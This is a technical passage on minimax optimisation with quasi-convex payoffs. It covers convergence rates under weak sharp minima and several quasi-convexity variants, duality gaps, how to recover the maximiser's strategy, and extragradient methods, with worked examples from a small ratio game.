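The iteration counts so far assume the Hölder condition, which limits how fast φ can rise away from its minimisers. Convergence can be much faster if φ also rises at some minimum rate, because φ(x_k) − v then stays large while x_k is far from the minimisers. Several recent papers also strengthen or weaken quasi-convexity. In a game, such assumptions are usually easiest to check for each payoff f(·, y) separately, so it matters whether φ inherits them.

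### Weak sharp minima

The function φ has weak sharp minima of order q if, for some μ > 0,

φ(x) − v ≥ μ·dist(x, X*)^q for every x in X.

For example, |x| satisfies this with q = 1 and x² with q = 2. The order q cannot be smaller than the Hölder order p, because near X* the lower bound on φ would then exceed the upper bound.

Let d_k be the distance from x_k to X*. With λ = 1, the dynamic rule takes steps of length r_k = ((φ(x_k) − v)/L)^(1/p), and the basic inequality becomes d_{k+1}² ≤ d_k² − r_k². The growth condition makes r_k at least (μ/L)^(1/p)·d_k^(q/p). If q = p, this is a fixed fraction of d_k, so

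d_{k+1}² ≤ (1 − (μ/L)^(2/p))·d_k²,

and convergence is linear. If q > p, the guaranteed fraction shrinks as the iterates approach X*, and convergence is sublinear. Hu and colleagues prove these rates along with others for the simpler step rules:

| Step rule | Growth | Distance to X* after k steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic | q = p | Shrinks geometrically to 0 |
| Dynamic | q > p | Order k^(−p/(2(q−p))) |
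| Constant, v_k = s | q ≥ 2p | Shrinks geometrically to order s^(p/q) |
| Diminishing, v_k = ck^(−a) with 0 < a < 1 | q = 2p | Order k^(−a/2) |

The last two rows also require φ to have bounded sublevel sets, and for q > 2p the constant step must be small enough. The paper's definition requires q ≥ 1, so the first row formally covers only p = q = 1. But the proof does not use this restriction, and the result also holds for √|x|, where p = q = 1/2.

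For p = 1 and q = 2, the dynamic rule gives d² ≤ L²/(μ²K) after K steps. Over the next K steps, the squares of the r_k sum to at most this bound, so the smallest r_k is at most L/(μK). The best point found in 2K steps therefore has φ within L²/(μK) of v. Without the growth condition, the guaranteed error falls only as 1/√K.

If the best responses are accurate only to ε, all three rules can stall at a distance of order (ε/μ)^(1/q), where φ may exceed v by only ε. The constant rule adds an error that depends on s. For the dynamic rule with p = q = 1, the bound levels off at √2·ε/μ. For the diminishing rule, Hu and colleagues state that the distance approaches its final level geometrically, but their proof supports only a slower rate. Because the steps shrink, each removes a smaller fraction of the excess over that level, so the excess falls like exp(−bk^(1−a)) for some b > 0 instead of exp(−bk).

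### Linear convergence in the ratio game

In the numerical ratio game, φ(u) = max{2u, (1 − u)/(2 − u)} has a kink at its minimum, u* ≈ 0.219. To the right of u*, φ rises with slope 2. To the left, φ is concave and falls towards u*, so its average steepness between u and u* is smallest at u = 0, where it is (0.5 − 0.438)/0.219 ≈ 0.281. The game therefore has p = q = 1, L = 2 and μ ≈ 0.281.

The dynamic step, (φ(u) − v)/2, reaches u* in one step from any point to its right, but from the left it covers only 14 to 16 per cent of the remaining distance. The general bound guarantees a reduction of only about 1 per cent per step, because 1 − (μ/L)² is about 0.98 and each step multiplies the distance by at most the square root of this. Under that bound, getting from u = 0 to within 0.01 of u* could take about 310 steps, but the method needs 19.

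Every ratio game with finitely many columns and positive S has weak sharp minima of order 1. Let M(x) be the maximum of x·(Rⱼ − vSⱼ) over all columns j. M is 0 on X* and positive elsewhere on X. Because M is a maximum of finitely many linear functions, Hoffman's bound, a standard result on linear inequalities, implies that M(x) is at least a positive constant times the distance from x to X*. The denominators x·Sⱼ never exceed the largest entry of S, so φ(x) − v is at least M(x) divided by that entry. The dynamic rule therefore converges linearly in all these games, although μ depends on the matrices and can be very small.

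### What to do when v is unknown

When v is unknown, the dynamic rule can use a lower estimate t, such as a payoff that the maximiser can guarantee. In the ratio game, y = (0.2, 0.8) guarantees 0.4. With t = 0.4 in place of v, the method moves from u = 0.9 to 0.2, then alternates between 2/9 and 0.2 forever. At both points φ is 4/9, which is 0.006 above v, and the method can get closer only if t is improved.

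Bisection does this systematically. Suppose p = q = 1, let h be the lowest value of φ found so far, and let l be a lower bound on v. Bisection sets t = (l + h)/2 and δ = (h − l)/4, then runs the method from the best point found, with steps of length (φ(x_k) − t)/L.

If t ≥ v, every step from a point with φ > t + δ lowers the squared distance to X* by at least (δ/L)². Sharpness limits the starting distance to (h − l)/μ, so in this case the method must find a point with φ ≤ t + δ within 16(L/μ)² steps. If it finds one, the value of φ there replaces h. If it doesn't, t must be below v, so t replaces l. Either way the interval loses at least a quarter of its length. The number of steps per round does not depend on the length of the interval, so convergence is still linear. In the ratio game a round takes at most 812 steps.

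Another option is to shrink the steps geometrically, an idea that Hu and colleagues trace to Shor and Goffin's work on convex functions. Suppose the starting point is within D of X*. While the distance to X* exceeds D/2, each step of length Dμ/(2L) lowers the squared distance by at least D²μ²/(4L²). After 3(L/μ)² steps, 153 in the ratio game, the distance is at most D/2, and the method can halve D and repeat. This scheme needs no value estimates, but both schemes need μ. If the guess for μ is too large, the steps can shrink too quickly and the method may stall before it reaches the minimum.

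### Strong quasi-convexity

Polyak introduced strongly quasi-convex functions in 1966. A function h is strongly quasi-convex with modulus σ > 0 if, for all x and z and all t between 0 and 1,

h((1−t)x + tz) ≤ max{h(x), h(z)} − (σ/2)·t(1−t)·‖x − z‖².

A strongly quasiconvex function is never constant along a segment, and if it is lower semicontinuous, it has exactly one minimiser on any closed convex set. Grad, Lara and Marcavillaca (2024) survey this class in *Strongly quasiconvex functions*. It includes √‖x‖ on bounded sets. It also includes ratios whose numerator is nonnegative and strongly convex (still convex after subtracting a small multiple of ‖x‖²) and whose denominator is positive, concave and bounded above.

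Taking the maximum over y preserves this property. For any y, the payoff at a point between x and z is at most max{f(x, y), f(z, y)} minus the quadratic term, and so at most max{φ(x), φ(z)} minus the same term. Grad and colleagues state the result for finitely many functions, with φ taking the smallest of their moduli. The argument also applies to infinitely many payoffs that share a modulus.

The maximum of several payoffs may not have a sharp minimum, even if each payoff does. Let e = (1, 0), and let the maximiser choose between the payoffs ‖x − e‖ and ‖x + e‖. Each has a sharp minimum of order 1, but their maximum φ, which is minimised at the origin, rises only quadratically near it along the second axis, since φ(0, s) = √(1 + s²).

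In ratio games, φ can have a sharp minimum without being strongly quasi-convex. If the minimiser has two actions, as in the numerical example, each payoff is monotone in u with a slope of at least 1/4 in absolute value, and φ is strongly quasi-convex with modulus 1/2. If the minimiser has three or more actions, a ratio of linear functions is constant along segments through every interior point of X. Some column is a best response throughout an open region, so φ is also constant along a segment there and cannot be strongly quasi-convex, although its minimum is still sharp.

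Strong quasi-convexity implies φ(x) − v ≥ (σ/8)‖x − x*‖², so it gives weak sharp minima of order 2. It also helps more directly, by making the length of the gradient useful again. Suppose the payoffs are continuously differentiable in x, and let g be the gradient of f(·, y) at x for a best response y. Since f(x*, y) ≤ v ≤ f(x, y), a first-order condition in the survey gives

g·(x − x*) ≥ (σ/2)‖x − x*‖².

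If no gradient is longer than C, a projected step along −βg therefore satisfies

d_{k+1}² ≤ (1 − βσ)d_k² + β²C².

With β = 2/(σ(k + 1)) at step k, induction gives d_k² ≤ 4C²/(σ²k) for k ≥ 2. This choice of β depends on σ but not on v.

Grad and colleagues also report linear convergence for gradient descent without constraints, provided the gradient is Lipschitz and the steps are short enough. This result rarely applies to φ, which tends to have a kink at its minimum. In the ratio game, the slope jumps from −0.315 to 2 at u*, so gradient descent with a fixed multiplier keeps crossing u*. The result can apply if f is strongly concave in y and has Lipschitz gradients, because the best response is then unique and φ has a Lipschitz gradient too.

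The proximal point method converges linearly even when φ has kinks. From x_k it moves to a global minimiser over X of

φ(z) + ‖z − x_k‖²/(2β).

However, this subproblem may be harder than the original problem. Grad and colleagues note that adding such a quadratic preserves quasi-convexity for every centre and every β only if the original function is convex. For a nonconvex φ, the subproblem can therefore have several separate local minima.

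### Star quasi-convexity

Khanh and Lara (2026), in *Star Quasiconvexity*, require the inequality only on segments that end at a minimiser x*. For λ between 0 and 1,

h(λx* + (1−λ)z) ≤ h(z) − (σ/2)·λ(1−λ)·‖z − x*‖².

The function is star quasi-convex if this holds with σ = 0 and strongly star quasi-convex if it holds with σ > 0. For σ = 0, the condition says that every sublevel set is star-shaped at x*, meaning that it contains the whole segment from x* to each of its points. The function therefore never decreases along a ray from x*. Its sublevel sets need not be convex, and in one of Khanh and Lara's examples they look like four-leaf clovers.

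This weaker condition is enough for the proximal method. Let x⁺ be the point that follows x. A small move from x⁺ towards x* cannot lower the subproblem's objective, so the quadratic term must rise at least as fast as φ falls. This gives

(σ/2)‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ (x⁺ − x)·(x* − x⁺)/β,

and expanding the product on the right yields

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖²/(1 + βσ).

Increasing β can make convergence arbitrarily fast, but it also brings the subproblem closer to the original problem. The theorem gives a convergence rate for the distance but not for the values of φ. The linear rates that Khanh and Lara collect for gradient descent and its accelerated variants still require a Lipschitz gradient.

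Taking the maximum over y can destroy star quasi-convexity. Let x range over the plane, and let the maximiser choose between

min{|x₁|, |x₂|} and min{|x₁ − 1|, |x₂ − 1|}.

The sublevel sets of the first payoff are star-shaped at (0, 0), and those of the second at (1, 1). But φ is 0 only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its lowest sublevel set consists of two separate points. Making both payoffs strongly star quasi-convex, by adding a tenth of the squared distance from each payoff's own centre, does not help. φ is then 0.1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but at least 1/2 on the line x₁ = x₂, so no minimiser lies on that line. Since swapping the coordinates leaves φ unchanged, it still has at least two minimisers. The maximum does have the property if all the payoffs share the minimiser x*, but then x* is a best response to every y and the game is trivial.

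### Weak quasi-convexity

Dey and Reich (2026), in *Weak Quasi-Convexity*, go in the other direction and allow a quadratic violation. A function h is weakly quasi-convex with modulus ρ > 0 if

h((1−t)x + tz) ≤ max{h(x), h(z)} + (ρ/2)·t(1−t)·‖x − z‖².

(An older notion with the same name is a condition on the gradient, unrelated to this inequality.) If every payoff f(·, y) has modulus ρ, then φ does too, by the same argument as for strong quasi-convexity. So if two strategies at distance D both have φ ≤ v + ε, their midpoint has φ ≤ v + ε + ρD²/8.

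The class of weakly quasi-convex functions contains every function whose gradient is Lipschitz with constant ρ, including sin x, so a local minimum need not be global. Weak quasi-convexity also does not guarantee a saddle point. For example, with x and y in [−1, 1], the payoff −(x − y)² is concave in y and weakly quasi-convex in x with ρ = 2. The min-max value is 0, because the maximiser can choose y = x once x is known. When y is known instead, the minimiser chooses the endpoint farther from y, so the maximiser's best choice is y = 0 and the max-min value is −1.

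Dey and Reich therefore assume that a saddle point (x*, y*) exists. If φ is also differentiable, they prove that

∇φ(x)·(x − x*) ≥ −(ρ/2)‖x − x*‖² for every x in X.

For ρ = 0 this is the Minty inequality, which implies that the direction −∇φ(x) never points away from x*, but for ρ > 0 it can. A point x* that satisfies the inequality also need not be a minimiser. In Dey and Reich's example, the function −x³ on x ≤ 1/3 satisfies the inequality at x* = 0 with ρ = 2, although 0 is not a minimiser.

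They do not analyse an algorithm, and their inequality is not enough to prove that one converges. For a gradient step with multiplier β and gradients no longer than C, it gives only

d_{k+1}² ≤ (1 + βρ)d_k² + β²C²,

which allows the distance to x* to grow at every step.

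## Recovering and checking an approximate saddle point

Minimising φ gives a strategy for the minimiser only. The best responses computed along the way are poor candidates for the maximiser's strategy. In the numerical ratio game, each of them is a single column, and the minimiser can reduce the payoff to 0 by choosing the row where R has a 0 in that column. Knowing x* exactly does not help, because both columns and every mixture of them give the same payoff v against x* ≈ (0.219, 0.781).

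The maximiser needs a separate objective, the guarantee function

ψ(y) = min over x of f(x, y),

which is the least that y can earn. Its maximum is the max-min value. If f is quasi-concave in y for every x, then ψ is quasi-concave, by the same intersection argument that makes φ quasi-convex. In a ratio game, ψ(y) is the smallest of the rows' ratios. If q is the probability of the first column in the numerical example, then

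ψ = min{2q, (1 − q)/(2 − q)}.

The two expressions are the same as in φ because R and S are symmetric.

### The duality gap

The duality gap of a pair (x, y) is φ(x) − ψ(y). Adding and subtracting f(x, y) splits it into two parts:

φ(x) − ψ(y) = [φ(x) − f(x, y)] + [f(x, y) − ψ(y)].

The first bracket is what the maximiser could gain by deviating alone, and the second is what the minimiser could gain. Both are nonnegative, so the gap is too, and it is zero exactly at saddle points. In *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, Goktas and Greenwald (2022) use the same sum of gains for games with any number of players and call it exploitability.

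An ε-saddle point is a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. A pair with a gap of at most ε is an ε-saddle point, because the gap is the sum of the two players' largest possible gains and neither gain is negative. Conversely, an ε-saddle point has a gap of at most 2ε, as Orabona (2019) also notes in *Online Learning*.

Suppose now that the game has a value v, and that x̂ and ŷ satisfy φ(x̂) ≤ v + ε₁ and ψ(ŷ) ≥ v − ε₂. Subtracting gives

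φ(x̂) − ψ(ŷ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂,

so (x̂, ŷ) is an (ε₁ + ε₂)-saddle point. The proof uses no convexity, and it does not matter whether x̂ and ŷ come from the same computation.

Checking a pair (x̂, ŷ) does not require knowing v. Since ψ(ŷ) ≤ v ≤ φ(x̂), a gap φ(x̂) − ψ(ŷ) of 0.01 shows that each strategy is within 0.01 of optimal. The payoff f(x̂, ŷ) is a much worse test because it can equal v even when one of the strategies is far from optimal. In the ratio game, x* against the first column gives a payoff of exactly v, but that column guarantees only 0, so the gap is 0.438.

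The check requires a global maximum over y and a global minimum over x. If either search stops short of the global optimum, the computed gap is too small. One example is the payoff −y³ + xy from the earlier tests of EXOTIC, with y in [−1, 1]. Both gradients vanish at (0, 0), so a gradient search that starts there finds no better reply for either player, and the computed gap is 0. But when x = 0, choosing y = −1 gives a payoff of 1, so the true gap is 1. If the two searches are accurate to δ₁ and δ₂, adding δ₁ + δ₂ to the computed gap gives a valid upper bound on the true gap.

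### A gap that does not close

When max-min is smaller than min-max, every pair has a gap at least as large as the difference. In the game with payoff (x − y)², ψ is 0 everywhere and φ(x) = (1 + |x|)², so the gap is at least 1. At x = 0 and y = 1/√2, each player can gain 1/2. This pair is therefore a 1/2-saddle point with a gap of 1, so the factor of 2 in Orabona's bound cannot be improved. The gap may stay positive even if the maximiser alone uses a mixed strategy. In the square-root game, it is then still at least 1 − √2/2 ≈ 0.29.

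The gap may also stop shrinking because the algorithm has stalled, even if the game has a value. We can use the iteration counts to tell the two cases apart. Suppose they guarantee that φ(x̂) is within η₁ of its minimum and ψ(ŷ) is within η₂ of its maximum. If the game has a value, the gap is then at most η₁ + η₂. A larger gap therefore proves that the game has no value, provided the constants used to compute the iteration counts are correct.

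If a game has a value but no saddle point, the gap can be arbitrarily small but never zero. In an example by Orabona, the payoff is xy and both players choose from the interval (0, 1], which excludes the minimiser's optimal choice, x = 0. The pair (δ, δ) then has a gap of δ.

### Averaging the best responses

For payoffs that are convex in x and concave in y, one usually obtains the opponent's strategy by averaging. Gao, Kroer and Goldfarb (2019) point out in *Increasing iterate averaging for solving saddle-point problems* that most first-order methods for such games have guarantees only for the uniform average of the points they visit. The proof for best responses is short and shows where convexity is needed.

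Let g_k be an ordinary subgradient of f(·, y_k) at x_k, with its length intact, and let the method move from x_k to x_k − β_k g_k and project onto X. Let ȳ be the average of the responses y_k with weights w_k proportional to β_k. Then for every x,

f(x, ȳ) ≥ Σ w_k f(x, y_k) ≥ Σ w_k φ(x_k) − Σ w_k g_k·(x_k − x).

The left inequality is concavity in y, and the right one is the subgradient inequality in x. Expanding the squared distance from x_{k+1} to x, as in the basic inequality, shows that the last sum is at most

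(D² + C²Σβ_k²)/(2Σβ_k),

where D is the diameter of X and C bounds the lengths of the subgradients. The weighted average of the φ(x_k) is at least as large as the lowest of them. So the best x_k and ȳ together have a gap no larger than this bound, which is DC/√K for K equal steps with β = D/(C√K). Orabona proves a more general version in which any online learning algorithm may choose the x_k.

*Tutorial on Mirror Descent* (Nemirovski, 2012) also weights each point by its step size β_k. A normalised method takes steps of length v_k, which corresponds to β_k = v_k/‖g_k‖, so the proof gives less weight to responses with steep payoffs. A plain average can fail even in a matrix game. Suppose the two columns have payoffs 2u and 1 − u, where u is the probability of the first row. The value is 2/3, at u = 1/3. Because its directions have unit length, the method lands on each side of this point about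 equally often, so the average response is (1/2, 1/2), which has payoff (1 + u)/2 and guarantees only 1/2. Dividing these weights by the absolute slopes 2 and 1 and rescaling gives (1/3, 2/3), which guarantees 2/3.

Neither of the two inequalities in the proof follows from quasi-convexity. If f is only quasi-concave in y, this guarantees only that f(x, ȳ) is at least the smallest of the f(x, y_k), which may be far below their average. A quasi-subgradient at x_k does not bound how much the payoff changes away from x_k.

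### The failure in the ratio game

In the earlier run on the numerical ratio game, each step moves u left when the first column is the best response and right when the second is. No step leaves [0, 1], so the total distances moved left and right differ by at most 1, while both grow without limit. Since consecutive steps have nearly the same length, the two columns are the best response equally often in the long run, and the average response tends to (0.5, 0.5).

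Against (0.5, 0.5), the first row gives a payoff of 1 and the second gives 0.5/1.5, so (0.5, 0.5) guarantees 1/3. The value is about 0.438, so the gap cannot fall below about 0.105, however many steps the method takes. After the thirteen steps in the earlier table, the first column has appeared seven times and the second six, and their average guarantees 6/19 ≈ 0.316.

The weights from the convex proof make this worse. At u* the two payoffs have slopes 2 and −0.315. Weights inversely proportional to the absolute values of these slopes are (0.136, 0.864), which guarantee only 0.272. The subgradient inequality fails because, at u = 1, the tangent to the second column's payoff at u* has height 0.19, while the payoff itself is 0. Concavity in y also fails. At u = 1/2 the columns have payoffs 1 and 1/3, but an even mixture has payoff 0.6, below their average of 2/3.

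The slopes that do work are the quasi-subgradients from Yen and Muu's rule, which for a ratio a/b with current value α are the gradients of a − αb. At u* the functions are 2u − v for the first column and (1 − u) − v(2 − u) for the second, with slopes 2 and −(1 − v) ≈ −0.562. Weighting the columns by 1/2 and 1/0.562 gives (0.219, 0.781), which is y*. Dividing each response in the table's thirteen steps by its own slope gives (0.242, 0.758), which guarantees 0.431.

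The matrix game R − vS has value 0. By a lemma of Schroeder, quoted in *Generalized Fractional Programming Duality* (Chandra, Craven and Mond, 1986), it also has the same optimal strategies as the ratio game. The payoff of R − vS is linear in u. With weights inversely proportional to the slopes, the two slopes cancel, so the payoff is 0 and the ratio is v for every u.

This calculation for one small game does not give a recovery rule for quasi-convex payoffs, because it relies on the linear game R − vS, which a general quasi-convex payoff does not have. A quasi-subgradient generally has no natural length to divide by.

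### A second run, on ψ

The most direct remedy is to run the same algorithm for the other player. The directions come from −f(x_k, ·), where x_k minimises f(·, y_k), and the method keeps the y with the highest ψ so far. All the earlier results hold with the players exchanged if f is quasi-concave in y and −ψ satisfies a Hölder condition. The best x from the first run and the best y from the second then form an (ε₁ + ε₂)-saddle point.

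In the numerical example, a run on ψ from q = 1 with the same step lengths passes through the same numbers as the run on φ, because the matrices are symmetric. After thirteen steps, the highest ψ is 0.4379 and the lowest φ is 0.4385. The gap is about 0.0006, or 1/160 of the limit for plain averaging.

The running time of the second run depends on how hard it is to minimise f(·, y) over x. In a ratio game, this is as easy as finding the maximiser's best response. If f(·, y) is pseudo-convex, a local solver is enough. For other quasi-convex payoffs, the inner problem may need a subgradient run of its own. With p = 1, about 1/η² outer steps with about 1/η² inner steps each give a total of about 1/η⁴ inner steps, up to constants. Each inner step also needs a normal vector to a sublevel set, which Frenk and colleagues warn is not easy to find in general.

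Some applications do not need y. In robust optimisation, the maximiser represents unknown data, such as uncertain returns in a portfolio problem, and the user wants only an x that performs well in the worst case. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2016) treats such problems as games that are convex in x but need not be concave in y. These games may have no pure saddle point, and the quantity to check is φ(x).

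### Searching among the responses already found

The responses from the run on φ can be combined into a good strategy for the maximiser, but one has to find the right weights. Suppose each payoff f(·, y) is Lipschitz in x with constant L and the run uses constant steps of length s = η/L. After more than (DL/η)² steps, every x in X has a payoff of at least v − η against at least one of the responses y₁, …, y_K.

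To prove this, suppose some z in X has a payoff below v − η against all of them. For any k and any t below s, the point z + t·g_k then has a payoff below v against y_k, and so below φ(x_k) = f(x_k, y_k). By the definition of a quasi-subgradient, g_k·(z + t·g_k − x_k) ≤ 0. Letting t approach s gives g_k·(x_k − z) ≥ s, so the squared distance from x_k to z falls by at least 2s² − s² = s² at every step. It starts at D² or less and cannot become negative, so there are at most D²/s² = (DL/η)² steps.

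Sion's theorem now applies to the smaller game in which the maximiser chooses from the convex hull of the responses. The minimiser still cannot hold the payoff below v − η there, so some weighted average ŷ of the responses guarantees at least v − η against every x. By the Helly argument, d + 1 of the responses are enough, where d is the dimension of X.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but does not give them. One still has to choose the right d + 1 responses and then maximise ψ over their weights, with a global minimisation over x for each set of weights tried. The search therefore takes less computation than a full second run when Y has many more dimensions than X. In the numerical example the hull of the two columns is all of Y, so the search saves no computation.

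For ratio games a linear program finds the weights. Schroeder (1970), in *Linear Programming Solutions to Ratio Games*, approximates the value and both strategies by solving a sequence of linear programs with a changing parameter. After a run on φ, a single program can be enough. Let t be the lowest φ found, with t = v + δ, and let y be the maximiser's optimal strategy in the matrix game R − tS. Since y* keeps the payoff of R − vS at or above 0, it keeps that of R − tS at or above −δ·s_max, where s_max is the largest entry of S. The strategy y does at least as well, and dividing by x·Sy gives

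ψ(y) ≥ v − δ(s_max/s_min − 1),

where s_min is the smallest entry. In the example, s_max/s_min is 2, so the error in ψ is no larger than the error in φ. With t = 0.43854 from the thirteen steps, the program gives y ≈ (0.2192, 0.7808), and the gap is about 0.0001. The price is a linear program over the whole matrix, or over only a few columns if one already knows which of them matter.

Chandra and colleagues extend Schroeder's lemma to a list of nonlinear ratios aᵢ(x)/bᵢ(x) that meet the conditions of Yen and Muu's rule. In their game, the maximiser chooses weights yᵢ, and the payoff is Σyᵢaᵢ(x)/Σyᵢbᵢ(x). The game has the same φ as the original list, and it has a saddle point by Sion's theorem if X is compact. The expected payoff of an ordinary mixed strategy would be the weighted average of the ratios, so y is not a mixed strategy in that sense.

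### Why not minimise the gap directly

The gap φ(x) − ψ(y) is zero exactly at saddle points. Minimising it over x and y together in a single run means minimising a function that may not be quasi-convex, even though it is the sum of a quasi-convex function of x and a quasi-convex function of y. By the Debreu–Koopmans theorem of 1982, as stated in *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications* (Lara, 2026), a separable sum can be quasi-convex only if at most one of its terms is nonconvex. The gap is therefore never quasi-convex when φ and −ψ are both nonconvex.

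The gap can fail to be quasi-convex even when only one of its terms is nonconvex. In the numerical ratio game, −ψ is convex but φ is not. The pairs (u, q) = (0, 1/36) and (1/5, 0) both have a gap of 4/9 ≈ 0.4444, but their midpoint has a gap of 0.4459, so the sublevel set at 4/9 is not convex.

A subgradient method can fail as a result. Let the payoff be x³ + y, with both players choosing from [−1, 1]. The saddle point is (−1, 1), and the gap is x³ − y + 2, with gradient (3x², −1). A joint method starts at (1, 0), divides this gradient by its length and takes steps of length 1/(2√k). The y-part of the gradient always has size 1, so the x-part of each step is tiny near x = 0. The iterates converge to (0, 1), where the gap is 1. Separate runs for x and y with the same step lengths reach x = −1 after seven steps and y = 1 after three, because each run scales its own direction to length 1.

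At (0, 1) the joint gradient is (0, −1). The pair (−0.5, 0.9) has a smaller gap, 0.975, but lies on the wrong side of the hyperplane perpendicular to this gradient. So the gradient is not a quasi-subgradient of the gap, and the basic inequality does not apply.

Lara shows that a separable sum of quasi-convex functions that each have a minimiser is still star quasi-convex with respect to the combined minimiser. So if the gap is differentiable, the step direction, which is its negative gradient, never points away from a saddle point. But the gradient can be perpendicular to the direction of the saddle point, as it is at (0, 1), and then a step makes no progress.

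Goktas and Greenwald rewrite the minimisation of exploitability as another minimax problem. For two players with opposite payoffs, it is

min over (x, y) of max over (x′, y′) of [f(x, y′) − f(x′, y)].

They prove convergence to an equilibrium when the bracket is convex in (x, y) and concave in (x′, y′). Quasi-convex payoffs bring back the same difficulty, because the bracket is again a separable sum when x′ and y′ are fixed. For other smooth payoffs, their general guarantee is only a stationary point of a regularised exploitability.

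Separate runs also let us pair the visited x with the lowest φ and the visited y with the highest ψ, even if they occur at different steps. The gap of this pair is no larger than that of any pair (x_k, y_k) from the same step.

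## Methods that update both players at once

The runs on φ and ψ both need a best response at every step. Many algorithms avoid this by moving x and y together, using only the gradients of f at the current pair. Each step takes little computation, but each player's objective changes whenever the other player moves, which can keep the pair from converging.

### Descent-ascent and extragradient

The simplest such method is gradient descent-ascent. From the pair (x, y) it moves to

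x⁺ = x − β∇_x f(x, y) and y⁺ = y + β∇_y f(x, y),

then projects each point back onto its strategy set. With z = (x, y) and F(z) = (∇_x f, −∇_y f), the step before projection is z⁺ = z − βF(z).

The payoff xy on the whole plane has its only saddle point at the origin. Here F(z) = (y, −x), which is perpendicular to z, so every step is at right angles to the direction of the saddle point. By Pythagoras, each step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1 + β², and the pair spirals outwards. Shorter steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. In the limit of infinitely short steps, the pair follows a circle around the origin.

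The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, looks one step ahead:

1. Take a trial step to z̄ = z − βF(z).
2. Return to z and take the real step with the gradients found at the trial point, z⁺ = z − βF(z̄).

For the payoff xy, the trial point z̄ is slightly further round the circle, where F has turned enough that −F(z̄) points partly inwards. Each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − β² + β⁴, which is below 1 whenever β < 1. With β = 1/2, this factor is about 0.81, compared with 1.25 for descent-ascent.

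### The Minty condition

Standard convergence proofs for extragradient assume the Minty condition, which requires a single point z* with

F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z in X × Y.

The joint update direction −F(z) then never points away from z*. If F is Lipschitz with constant L, a standard calculation gives

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − 2βF(z̄)·(z̄ − z*) − (1 − β²L²)‖z̄ − z‖².

Under the Minty condition the middle term cannot increase the distance, and for β < 1/L the last term reduces it at every step until a step using F(z) no longer moves z. The corresponding bound for descent-ascent ends with +β²‖F(z)‖² instead, so the Minty condition alone does not stop that method from spiralling outwards.

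If f is convex in x and concave in y, every saddle point satisfies the condition. The two subgradient inequalities give

F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ [f(x, y) − f(x*, y)] + [f(x, y*) − f(x, y)] = f(x, y*) − f(x*, y) ≥ 0.

Only part of this argument holds for quasi-convex payoffs. At any pair (x, y), either f(x*, y) ≤ f(x, y) or f(x, y) ≤ f(x, y*), because otherwise f(x*, y) would exceed f(x, y*), which is impossible at a saddle point. In the first case the minimiser's gradient step does not point away from x*, and in the second the maximiser's does not point away from y*. In either case, the other player's step may point away, and the definition of quasi-convexity does not limit the length of that player's gradient.

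### Ratio games without a Minty point

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the condition can fail in ratio games with two actions per player. Their matrices are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R, row 1 | −1 | δ |
| R, row 2 | −δ | 0 |
| S, row 1 | s | s |
| S, row 2 | 1 | 1 |

with s and δ between 0 and 1 and δ < (1 − s)/(2s). If u and q are the probabilities of the first row and the first column, the payoff is

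f(u, q) = (δ(u − q) − uq)/(1 − (1 − s)u),

and the only saddle point is u = q = 0. At u = q = 1, the Minty expression F(z)·(z − z*) equals (2sδ − (1 − s))/s², which is negative exactly when δ < (1 − s)/(2s). No other choice of z* satisfies the condition either.

In their simulations, extragradient with β = 0.01 nevertheless converged to the saddle point from u = q = 1. This game is an easy test, because plain descent-ascent with short steps also solves it. The slope of f in q is −(δ + u)/(1 − (1 − s)u), which is always negative, so the maximiser lowers q to 0 whatever the minimiser does. Once q is small enough, the slope in u is positive and the minimiser lowers u to 0 as well.

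Their second game, generated at random, is a harder test because the Minty inequality fails arbitrarily close to the saddle point. Extragradient still converged, but more slowly and with oscillations. Experiments on random games with several states gave similar results. Daskalakis and colleagues left open the problem of proving that extragradient with a constant step converges in every ratio game.

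The numerical ratio game from the earlier sections behaves like their second example. Let h(t) = −2t² + 5t − 1, which is zero at u* = q* ≈ 0.219, and let D = 1 + (1 − u)(1 − q) be the denominator of the payoff. The slopes of f are h(q)/D² in u and h(u)/D² in q, and the Minty expression simplifies to

2(u − u*)(q − q*)(u − q)/D².

This is negative at some points in every neighbourhood of the saddle point, for example wherever q > u > u*, so the Minty condition fails for z*. It also fails for every other point, because in a ratio game only a saddle point could satisfy it.

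With infinitely short steps, descent-ascent circles the saddle point in this game, as it does for xy. If H is a function with derivative h, then H(u) + H(q) stays constant along the path because the two players' contributions to its rate of change, −h(u)h(q)/D² and h(q)h(u)/D², cancel. The curves on which this sum is constant are closed loops around the saddle point. With steps of β = 0.1 in u and q, the distance to a nearby saddle point grows by about 1.3 per cent per step under descent-ascent and shrinks by about 1.2 per cent under extragradient. Extragradient therefore converges from nearby starting points even though the Minty condition fails.

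### Two players at different speeds

Daskalakis and colleagues have a proof for plain descent-ascent when one player learns much more slowly than the other. If x moves slowly enough, y gets close to a best response before x changes much. The slow player then in effect descends φ using approximate best responses.

Their theorem assumes bounded strategy sets, a smooth payoff and gradient domination. For the minimiser, gradient domination means that if another x would lower the payoff against the current y by some amount, then the first-order decrease in some direction is at least a fixed fraction of that amount. The corresponding condition must hold for the maximiser. Gradient domination excludes payoffs such as x³ on [−1, 1], whose slope is zero at 0 although its minimum is at −1.

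Ratio games satisfy it. Differentiating the ratio gives the identity

∇_x f(x, y)·(x − x′) = [(x′·Sy)/(x·Sy)]·[f(x, y) − f(x′, y)],

so the first-order change is the true change multiplied by a ratio of denominators, which is never smaller than the smallest entry of S divided by the largest.

For accuracy ε, the theorem uses step sizes proportional to ε⁸ for the minimiser and ε⁴ for the maximiser. After a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, the average of φ(x_k) over all the points visited is within ε of the minimum in expectation, even with noisy gradients. The guarantee doesn't cover the last point or the maximiser's strategy, so finding y takes a second run with the step sizes swapped.

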